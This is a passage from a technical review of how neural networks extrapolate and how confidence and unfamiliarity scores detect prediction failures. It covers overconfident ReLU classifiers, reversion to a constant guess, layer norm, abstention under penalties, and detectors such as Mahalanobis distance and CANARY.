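The size of the box depends on how far the function stays smooth. For example, 1/(x + 3) is smooth between −1 and 1 but infinite at −3, so the box can't extend that far. The theorem sets a stricter limit. For a 32-variable test function that is smooth for boxes up to 3 times the training range, it guarantees improvement only up to about 1.34 times that range. In the experiment, the error kept falling at 1.8 times.

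Extrapolation is less of a disadvantage with very many variables than with one, which Adcock and colleagues call a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one variable, the error inside the training range falls exponentially as the model gets larger, but keeping extrapolation stable means giving up that speed. With very many variables, the error inside the range already falls more slowly, as a power of m, and the error outside falls at the same rate for a box of suitable fixed size. The disadvantage is smaller partly because prediction inside the range is harder to begin with.

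Noise in the training answers limits the accuracy. If p is 1/2 and every training answer can be wrong by up to one part in a million, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of about a constant times one part in 10,000.

The neural networks in the theorem also differ from ordinary ones, because they are constructed by hand to imitate polynomials and the developer must know the size of the box in advance. Adcock and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks too. One task was to learn a formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs. Inside the training range, the error fell roughly as m^(−0.4), where m is the number of training examples. In a box 1.3 times as wide, it fell as m^(−0.19). Halving the error inside the training range thus takes about 6 times as many examples, while halving it in the wider box takes about 38 times as many. About 79% of the test inputs in that box were OOS, and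 the rest were in-distribution.

### Why results differ between tasks

The same standard network can fail completely on one OOS test and improve on another. Nzoyem compared four methods on two tasks. One was to learn cos(10x) + 0.5x with very little noise, and the other was to predict one air-quality sensor's reading from another's. All the test inputs labelled "outside" were OOS. The numbers are mean squared errors:

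| Method | Cosine, inside | Cosine, outside | Air quality, inside | Air quality, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.00021 | 2.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Engression | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| WeightCaster | 0.0019 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

On the cosine task, the standard network's error rose more than 11,000-fold outside the support. Three of the four methods did worse there than the straight line 0.5x, which ignores the wave and would have an error of about 0.5. The standard network and the Gaussian process had the lowest errors inside the support, which shows that a good fit there is little evidence of accuracy outside it.

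On the air-quality task, the standard network's error was lower outside the support than inside it. All four methods had similar errors inside the support, so most of that error was probably noise. The relation between the sensors may be less noisy and nearly linear at high readings. The Gaussian process did worse outside the support, perhaps because such models return to a default value away from their data, which is a poor guess if the trend continues.

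WeightCaster, Nzoyem's own method, divides the training range into rings around a chosen point and fits a straight line in each ring. It learns how the slope and intercept change from one ring to the next, then extends that sequence beyond the training range. The method assumes that these changes follow a regular sequence, although Nzoyem describes it as free of explicit assumptions about the task. Its predictions were about as confident outside the support as inside, even though its error on the cosine task was more than 180 times larger outside.

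A model can also be right for inputs that differ from its training data in one way and wrong for inputs that differ in another. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from a centre. One group of networks computed r exactly and learned only how the output depends on r. At angles missing from the training data, this group's error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar inputs. At new distances, its error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks. Both sets of test inputs were OOS, but changing the angle does not change r, so at new angles the learned part still received familiar values.

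### Distant inputs whose answers are already known

Rocha and colleagues found known answers far from the training data in the case of the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre. The test points, all out of support, lay between 2.2 and 4 units from the centre at the same angles.

The training data cover values of u = x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the test points have values from 4.84 to 16. A sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so a test point with u = 8 has the same answer as a training point with u = 1.72. A test point with u = 6 has no such match in the training data. The test points with matches lie in two bands, from 2.70 to 3.34 units from the centre and from 3.68 to 4. They made up 56.3% of the test points.

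These bands are mostly farther out than the points without partners, so the usual warning signs were misleading. The points with partners were on average 1.16 units from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for those without. Six standard networks also disagreed more about the points with partners. For identifying the points without partners, distance had an AUROC of about 0.31 and disagreement about 0.33, both worse than random.

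Rocha and colleagues conclude that a distance-based detector falsely abstains on the 56.3%, but this is true only for a system that can use the repetition. The six networks had an error of 4.43 on the points with partners and 4.21 on the others, although the correct values always lie between −1 and 1. A failure detector for those networks should have flagged both groups.

The 56.3% figure also depends on what we assume. It applies if we know only that the answers depend on u and repeat every 2π. We would know the answer at every test point if we knew that the rule was exactly sin(u), and at no test point if we assumed nothing.

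A program can sometimes find the rule that generated the data. Rocha and colleagues searched through formulas built from a fixed set of operations and recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points. The formula's error on the test points with partners was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is essentially rounding error. However, the data had no noise, and the set of operations included sine. A neural network built from sine units also had sine available and fitted the training data much better than a ReLU network, but its error at new distances was still above 1.

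When the sine was removed from the set of operations, the search returned a wrong formula without warning. That formula's mean squared error on the training data was 0.022, compared with about 10⁻³² for the correct one. The data had no noise, so the poor fit would have revealed the mistake. But the sine and its polynomial approximation differ by at most 0.007 on their training range, so with slightly noisy data a wrong rule could fit about as well as the right one.

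## What do models output far from their data, or when no answer is right?

A 7 cm part and a sensor reading of −3 cm both lie outside the factory's training support, but only the part has a correct answer. A better model could give a better answer for the part, while the only good output for the reading is a refusal. Papers that use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in the broad sense often treat the two cases as one.

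### When every answer is wrong

A picture of an aeroplane puts a cat-dog classifier in the same position as the −3 cm reading. Li and colleagues note that the model has "no hope" of a correct label. Most classifiers also have no way to refuse. The network computes a number for each class, called its *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are a for cat and b for dog, then

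p(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence against "cat" counts as evidence for "dog". The most cautious output is 50% each, which is also the right output for a blurred photo that could show either animal.

The probabilities from a cat-or-dog classifier are, in effect, conditional on the picture showing one of the two animals. Suppose the classifier outputs 90% "cat" for each photo in a group, and 90% of the photos that show a cat or a dog show a cat. If 20% of the group show neither animal, "cat" is right for only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the group.

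To count failures on inputs with no right answer, developers have to add refusal to the possible outputs and treat every other output as wrong. A classifier that labels such an input "cat" with 51% confidence is then as wrong as one that does so with 99% confidence. The lower confidence is useful only if a later step turns it into a refusal.

Some out-of-support (OOS) inputs, such as a photo of a skin disease the classifier has no label for, raise a similar problem. The best available response is to refuse until developers add the label and retrain the model.

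A model that predicts a number also outputs one for every input. For the −3 cm reading, a ReLU network that extended the nearly flat part of the curve near 0 cm would output about 0. Squaring the reading gives 9, and both values look equally normal because the training responses run from 0 to 25.

### Confidence that grows with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU classifier can become almost certain about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Take any input and multiply all its features by a growing number α. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some value of α the scaled input stays in one piece, and every logit follows a straight line. Suppose the lines are 0.5α + 1 for cat and 0.3α + 2 for dog. The difference is 0.2α − 1, which gives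 these probabilities:

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | p(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 95% |
| 40 | 21 | 14 | 99.9% |

As α grows further, p(cat) approaches 1. In almost every direction, some class's probability approaches 1 in the same way, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any piece. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break that condition. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes this happen at a larger α. If the constant is 10, p(cat) reaches 99.9% at α = 355 instead of 40. Adding a "neither" class doesn't solve the problem, because its logit is also a straight line and ends up highest only in directions where it has the largest slope.

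Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of four networks on their own test images, on unrelated images and on smoothed noise. They also scaled up random pixels until each network was 99.9% confident. The noise and nearly all the unrelated images have no correct label among the network's classes. If the task covers only those classes, these inputs are OOD in the narrow sense.

| Training images | Own test images | Unrelated images | Noise | Median α for 99.9% |
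|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Without scaling, confidence was lower on unrelated images than on familiar ones, but it was still high, at 80%. An even split over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would be 10%.

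The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and most of the scaled images had pixels above it. But when Hein and colleagues forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images.

They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76.4%. The median α rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became almost certain eventually. Some classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. In a *radial basis function* network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so the logits approach zero and the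 classes approach equal probability.

### Predictions that drift to a constant

For images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often become more cautious as inputs become less familiar. They drift towards the *optimal constant solution*, the best guess for a model that has to ignore its input:

c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, c)

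The sum is over the N training answers. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, c* is the frequency of each class, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10. For squared error, c* is the mean answer. If the model predicts both a mean and a spread, c* is the mean and spread of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. In five of them, classifiers were given corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes, clip art of objects they had been trained to recognize from product pictures, and, in two datasets, new subclasses of known classes. The other three datasets contained skin images from different countries, blurred faces for age estimation, and Amazon reviews by new users. The models included convolutional networks and a transformer for text.

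To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data, then averaged the probability it gave that each test example came from the test data. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the main models' predictions generally moved closer to the constant guess.

The score describes whole datasets, not single inputs, and it can be high even when the training data covers the region where the test inputs lie (an in-support shift). Kang and colleagues give the example of a test set made up of one distinctive kind of training image. For the Amazon reviews, they also kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified, which may have favoured uncertain predictions from the start.

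Almost all of these inputs still had a correct answer, so they are not OOD in the narrow sense. For example, a noisy photo of a car should still be labelled "car", and a sketch of a dog should be labelled "dog". The new subclasses are OOS, but it is unclear how many of the other inputs lay outside the training support. Results on these inputs don't establish what a model will do when no answer is correct, such as when a classifier with no aeroplane class is given a photo of an aeroplane.

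Models make this constant guess because the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to shrink inside the network. Each layer multiplies its features by weights and adds constants called *biases*. The weights respond strongly only to the few directions that were useful in training. An unfamiliar input's features tend to point in other directions, so the products get smaller with each layer until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced almost exactly the constant guess.

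For example, suppose the logit difference between cat and dog is 4s + 0.2, where s is the strength of the one feature that separates them. A typical cat has s = 1, which gives a 98.5% probability of "cat", and a typical dog has s = −1, which gives 2.2%. An unfamiliar picture with s = 0.1 gets 65%. At s = 0, only the bias of 0.2 remains and the output is 55%, which would be the constant guess if 55% of the training photos showed cats.

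The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to mislead a classifier, the altered digits produced larger features than unaltered digits did, and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. When a network estimated age from photos of faces, blurring the photos moved its predictions towards the constant. Adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a strong version of a feature that the network uses.

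### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues' theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested pictures with ordinary pixel values and restricted inputs to a length of at most 1 in their mathematical analysis. That analysis covers simplified ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. In the version with no biases at all, multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α, so the same network can give low confidence on an unfamiliar picture and high confidence on a scaled copy of it. For example, if the picture produces a logit difference of 0.05, the confidence is 51%. Scaling the picture by 100 raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

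Rocha and colleagues divide the cases differently. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that predict unbounded values without normalisation, and they list softmax among the features that prevent this. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it doesn't stop a classifier from being overconfident. Hein and colleagues' classifiers used softmax, and their confidence still approached 100%.

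Normalisation has a clearer effect. A *layer norm* subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If scaling the input makes all those numbers about α times as large, their standard deviation grows by about the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the scaling. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer norm keeps a network's expected output within a fixed limit at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow indefinitely. The proofs cover infinitely wide networks, but small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units behaved the same way.

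Their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in similar directions. In very high dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles, which may help explain why Kang and colleagues usually saw reversion even in networks without normalisation.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks on proteins with a surface area below a cutoff and tested them on larger ones, which were OOS. The R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without it, although both kinds of network did about equally well on smaller proteins. But a stable prediction can still be wrong. When the true relation was a straight line, the predictions of networks with a layer norm levelled off while the line continued. In a classifier, a logit difference that levels off at 7 still gives 99.9% confidence.

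### Transformers and language models

Transformers can assign high confidence to meaningless inputs, even though they normally contain many layer norms. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) used a search to produce unrecognisable images that convolutional and transformer classifiers label with near certainty, and found that the transformer was the easiest to fool. Li and colleagues found that both types of network also often give confident labels to ordinary photographs of classes absent from their training data.

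Some transformers predict from tables by reading the training rows together with the new row. In pretraining, the training rows and the new row always come from the same distribution. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that these models can therefore fail silently when new rows come from a different distribution. They argue that the models' predictions are less certain for shifted rows, and use this to build an alarm for whole batches of rows.

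A language model's default answer to unfamiliar questions depends on finetuning, the last stage of its training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to answer multiple-choice and trivia questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before finetuning. On unfamiliar test questions, the finetuned model's answers drifted towards a blind guess, the best single response to the unfamiliar questions in its finetuning data.

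To test this, they changed the answers to the unfamiliar training questions and left the familiar ones alone. When those answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model approached an even split among the four letters on unfamiliar test questions. When half of the answers were B and half were C, it approached an even split between B and C. In the trivia task, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer more often as questions became less familiar, but giving the same number of random questions that label did not. All the test questions had correct answers. They came from the same collection as the finetuning questions, so they were in-distribution for the finetuning data, but it is unclear whether they were in-distribution for the much larger pretraining data.

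Commercial products also vary in how often they refuse. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three systems that look up documents before answering. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. Each system received 18 questions three times, and the documents did not contain the answers. CustomGPT.ai's system answered 9 of the 54 times, OpenAI's 12 times and Google's 53 times, although Google's had an explicit instruction to decline. With so few questions, the gap between 9 and 12 is weak evidence of a difference between those two systems.

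Of those 74 answers, 45 were factually correct, presumably because the models had learned the facts in training. They still count as errors in the study because the systems' task was to answer from the documents. The 18 questions are OOD in the narrow sense if the task covers only questions answerable from the documents, but they are valid and have correct answers if it covers any factual question.

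### Making the default a refusal

If a network drifts towards a constant guess, developers can try to make that guess a safe one. Kang and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance that a label is correct is p, the expected reward for answering is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The expected score is 0.5 at 90% confidence and −0.5 at 70%. More generally, if a wrong answer loses k points, the threshold is k/(k + 1). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the equivalent formula for the penalty that produces a chosen threshold t, which is t/(1 − t). Many benchmarks have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and even a wild guess raises the expected score.

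The scoring rule can also change which system looks best. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, Google's system gave more correct answers than OpenAI's (96.8% against 94.8%), but with a penalty of 4 it scored lower (0.793 points per question against 0.862).

For an aeroplane, p is zero for both "cat" and "dog", so abstaining is always best. But the classifier's probabilities are calculated as if one of the labels were right. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, including abstaining, and chose the action with the highest predicted reward. On CIFAR-10, the constant prediction of the reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. A network that reverts to these values abstains, whereas an ordinary classifier reverts to 10% for each label and still picks one.

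Kang and colleagues compared the two designs on four of the datasets, where every input had a valid label. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and received clearly more reward than the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The comparison favours the reward-predicting network because the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold. A third system abstained below the best threshold, but it had used the shifted test data to calibrate its probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether predicting rewards is better than abstaining whenever confidence is below 80%, and they don't claim that their method is the best available.

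The same idea worked in the language-model study. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four choices scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but learned to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

However, a constant guess is not always cautious. If 95% of the training photos show cats, the constant guess for the reward of answering "cat" is 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. Abstaining earns only 0, so a network that reverts to the constant guess will answer "cat" for the aeroplane.

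Predicting a spread has a similar weakness. A model that reverted to the mean and standard deviation of the factory's training responses would output about 8.8 ± 8.2 for a 7 cm part. The correct response is 49, almost five standard deviations from that mean. The predicted spread covers only the responses of parts like those in the training data.

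## Do confidence and unfamiliarity scores find the wrong predictions?

A system can withhold a bad prediction only if some score separates it from the good ones. For classifiers, most scores measure either confidence or unfamiliarity. Confidence scores use the output probabilities or the logits, while unfamiliarity scores use the *features*, which here means the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the logits.

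### Four common scores

The simplest confidence score is the *highest softmax probability*, the probability of the predicted class:

confidence(x) = max over c of p(c | x)

If a classifier outputs 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% truck, its confidence is 0.70. This score measures how clearly the classifier favors one of the labels it knows. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 2 and 0. Because the size of the logits may indicate whether the input is familiar, some detectors use the largest logit instead.

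*Ensemble disagreement* compares the predictions of an ensemble's members. It uses the entropy H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. H is 0 bits if one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Then

disagreement(x) = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' H

Suppose one member of a two-model ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both members give an even split, the disagreement is zero. This measure is meant to show whether the training data determined one answer or allowed several. For models that predict a number, developers use the variance of the members' predictions instead.

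The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average. Write φ(x) for the features of x, μ_c for the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class. Then

distance(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each difference by the usual variation in that direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a distance of (2/2)² = 1. If it is 2 units away along the second feature instead, the distance is (2/0.5)² = 16.

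The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training example in feature space:

distance(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ₍ₖ₎‖

The nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If half of a class has a feature value near −3 and the other half has one near 3, a new input at 0 is at the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. Its nearest-neighbour distance is large because the closest training examples are about 3 units away. Both distances test whether the network's features for an input are unlike its features for the training data.

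### Differences that the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that none of these questions is the same as asking whether an input comes from another distribution, or close enough to replace it. They tested the feature-based scores on four networks trained on ImageNet. The foreign images came from three collections with other classes, so they were out-of-support (OOS) or out-of-distribution (OOD) in the narrow sense, depending on whether those classes belong to the task.

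To find out how well any feature-based score could do, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to separate familiar from foreign images using labelled examples of both. A real detector never has labelled examples of the foreign images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate held-out images. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, but it is a limit for linear rules, and a more flexible rule might do somewhat better.

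The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it counts differences in every direction, including those that don't help to separate familiar images from foreign ones. To measure this, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in both groups together and kept whichever number of them worked best (32, 64, 128 or 256). This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with one collection of foreign images made detection worse on the other two, so a developer who doesn't know which foreign images will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

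In other cases the features don't contain the difference. In the experiment with dogs, the ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of images from its own classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than random. The dogs are OOD in the narrow sense if the task covers only the three classes.

Confidence scores had different problems. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure which one to name even though the photographs are in-distribution (ID). Confidence scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also labelled many foreign images confidently. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, scores based on probabilities or logits accepted more than 60% of the foreign images on average across 14 networks.

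In a similar test with text, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI dataset passed the same confidence threshold. Li and colleagues count these as detection errors, but SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so its pairs are valid inputs, and accepting one is a mistake only when the model's answer is wrong.

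They also object to using ensemble disagreement for detection. With unlimited training data, they argue, all plausible models become identical, so disagreement disappears even though foreign inputs still exist. When they estimated the uncertainty of a single linear layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is weaker for flexible models, because even unlimited data from inside the support may not determine the answers outside it, as in Young's example with a hidden bit.

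### A defence of OOD detection

The critics agree that OOD detection is useful for new classes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a classifier without an aeroplane class is wrong about every aeroplane, so flagging one is never a false alarm. Li and colleagues also accept that pretraining on many classes usually improves detection. A network that has learned to name dog breeds is more likely to have features that separate dogs from cats.

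Some scores that seem unsound in principle may fail because of how the features are scaled. The Mahalanobis distance worked well on small image collections but was unreliable on ImageNet. Later researchers found that normalising the features solved much of the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, conclude that the idea was sound but the features were arranged in a way that didn't suit it. In their ImageNet tests, the normalised version was the best score in 34% of cases and the original in 6%.

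They also tried to choose a detector without any foreign examples, by using how tightly a network's features cluster by class to predict a shortlist of good scores. A predictor fitted to one type of convolutional network also worked on another. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the best score on the shortlist was 55–80% closer to the best possible result. But the shortlists contained about 8 of the 22 scores, and a user would still have to pick one. For ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

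This is a reasonable way to handle irrelevant directions, but it doesn't help with the dogs, because rescaling can't restore a difference that the features don't contain.

### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that the whole target is wrong. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = the correct answer}

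An ideal monitor accepts every input in the model's scope and rejects every other input. The scope depends on the model, so retraining can change which inputs the monitor should reject. The boundary that OOD research usually draws between familiar and unfamiliar data depends only on the task and the training set.

To compare the two targets, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew where each image came from. They used three training datasets and two networks for each. Some of the foreign images belonged to new classes. Others had been brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered by an attacker. The images from new classes are OOS or OOD, but it is unclear which kind of input the others are.

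Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network made errors on familiar images too. With the altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

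The 7% also depends on the share of foreign images in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. A perfect OOD detector flags only the new-class images, so it misses every error on familiar ones. If the two groups are equally common, it misses 6.3 of every 106.3 errors, or about 6%. If only 1% of images are from new classes, the network gets 6.24% of all images wrong on familiar classes and 1% on new ones, so the detector misses about 86% of the errors. Most deployed systems are probably closer to the second case than to the first.

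Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting foreign data were not always the best at catching errors. Their proposal requires little new work, since most test collections already have the labels needed to check each prediction.

Zhu and Zhang (2025) define failure detection in much the same way in *TrustLoRA*. A detector should accept correct predictions, including those on covariate-shifted inputs, and reject wrong predictions and all inputs from unknown classes. They warn that methods designed to detect new classes can make a model worse at detecting its ordinary errors.

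Research on landing aircraft by camera uses the idea of a model's scope but defines it in different ways. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines the scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, which also works for models that predict a number. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" if it does not activate the internal features the model needs for its prediction. By that definition, the model could still give a wrong answer on an input within its scope.

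### Benchmarks of detected failures

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on one task, ranking a classifier's errors. The test inputs included ID images, new subclasses of known classes, corrupted images and new classes. To create new subclasses from CIFAR-100, they held back one class from each larger group during training. For example, a network might learn "fish" from four kinds of fish and then be tested on a fifth, so images of the fifth kind are OOS.

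No score from the literature beat the highest softmax probability across all these conditions. With a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was:

| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subclasses (ID) | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New subclasses (OOS) | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes (OOS or OOD) | 0.238 | 0.219 |

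The Mahalanobis distance was better only for the new classes. A network can often name a new kind of fish correctly, so rejecting the image because it is unfamiliar removes a correct prediction. OOD methods did best when the new classes were very different from the training data, such as house numbers when the training data was animals.

The benchmark also exposed a rounding problem. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, which makes them impossible to rank. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Comparisons that used 32 bits may therefore have made the softmax score look worse than it was.

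Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier later compared 22 scores, including many newer ones, and their results partly support these findings. Simple scores based on probabilities were again best for finding errors on ID images. For images from other collections, the best type of score depended on the network and on how different the images were. With convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best on the closest collections, and scores that used class averages, decision boundaries or neighbours did best on the most distant. With fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions.

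The foreign images in these tests included street scenes, house numbers and textures. Most are OOD in the narrow sense if the task covers only the training classes. The results therefore don't show that the newer scores work for valid OOS inputs, where a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Adding unfamiliarity to confidence

Shin and Kim combined the two types of score in a detector called CANARY. Their starting point is that confidence is a single number, while the features of a typical transformer have 768 dimensions. If you change the features by a small amount v, confidence changes by approximately

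∇confidence · v

where ∇confidence is the gradient, the direction in which confidence rises fastest. A small change at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect, and 767 of the 768 dimensions are at right angles to it. The gradient differs between inputs, so the ignored directions differ too. Any other smooth score reduced to one number has the same limitation, including a distance. The argument shows only that a second score could add information, and experiments have to show which one does.

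Unfamiliarity scores alone were poor at finding errors. Shin and Kim tested ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, with corrupted and unusual images of the classes it knew. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.854, while the nearest-neighbour distance (0.494) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.423) were both worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5.

CANARY adds a more specific distance in four steps:

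1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. These mostly separate the classes, which confidence already measures. In a 768-dimensional network, 256 directions remain.
2. It measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour in the remaining directions, using only training images of the *predicted* class.
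3. It converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. Call these s_d for the distance and s_m for the confidence. Values near 0 are suspicious.
4. It combines them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_d, where developers choose the weight w using ordinary validation images.

Suppose an image has median confidence (s_m = 0.5) but an unusually large distance (s_d = 0.01). With w = 0.95, its combined score equals that of an image with a median distance and a confidence percentile of 0.41. With w = 0.70, the equivalent confidence percentile is 0.09. Shin and Kim's best weights ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence ranked errors well to 0.70 for those whose confidence ranked them worst. The distance therefore has little influence when confidence already ranks errors well.

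The tests covered five networks under 77 conditions each, for a total of 385 cases. The conditions were 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities, a collection of natural photographs that fool classifiers, and a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. All the images had a correct label, so none were OOD in the narrow sense, but it is unclear how many were OOS. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 cases by the risk-coverage curve and in 379 by AUROC. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.0002.

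Most of the improvements were small:

| Network | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

For ViT-B/16, the gain means that out of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, CANARY correctly orders about 8 more. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of this network that differed only in the final stage of training. The version whose confidence ranked errors less well on ordinary images gained 0.42 percentage points, and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore estimate the likely benefit before deployment. CANARY's main attraction is that it almost never made detection worse, while the other scores sometimes made it much worse.

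Comparing an image with its predicted class was important for the harder photographs. Measuring its distance to all training images helped less there, and for ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse. An image can be close to the training data as a whole but unusual for the class the network assigned to it. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY still can't catch an error if the image also looks typical of the wrong class in the remaining directions.

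### Confident errors in satellite images

A combined score with a weight of 0.95 still depends mostly on confidence, which can become much less useful under a strong shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features. Eight came pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven came pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features for four collections of satellite or aerial images.

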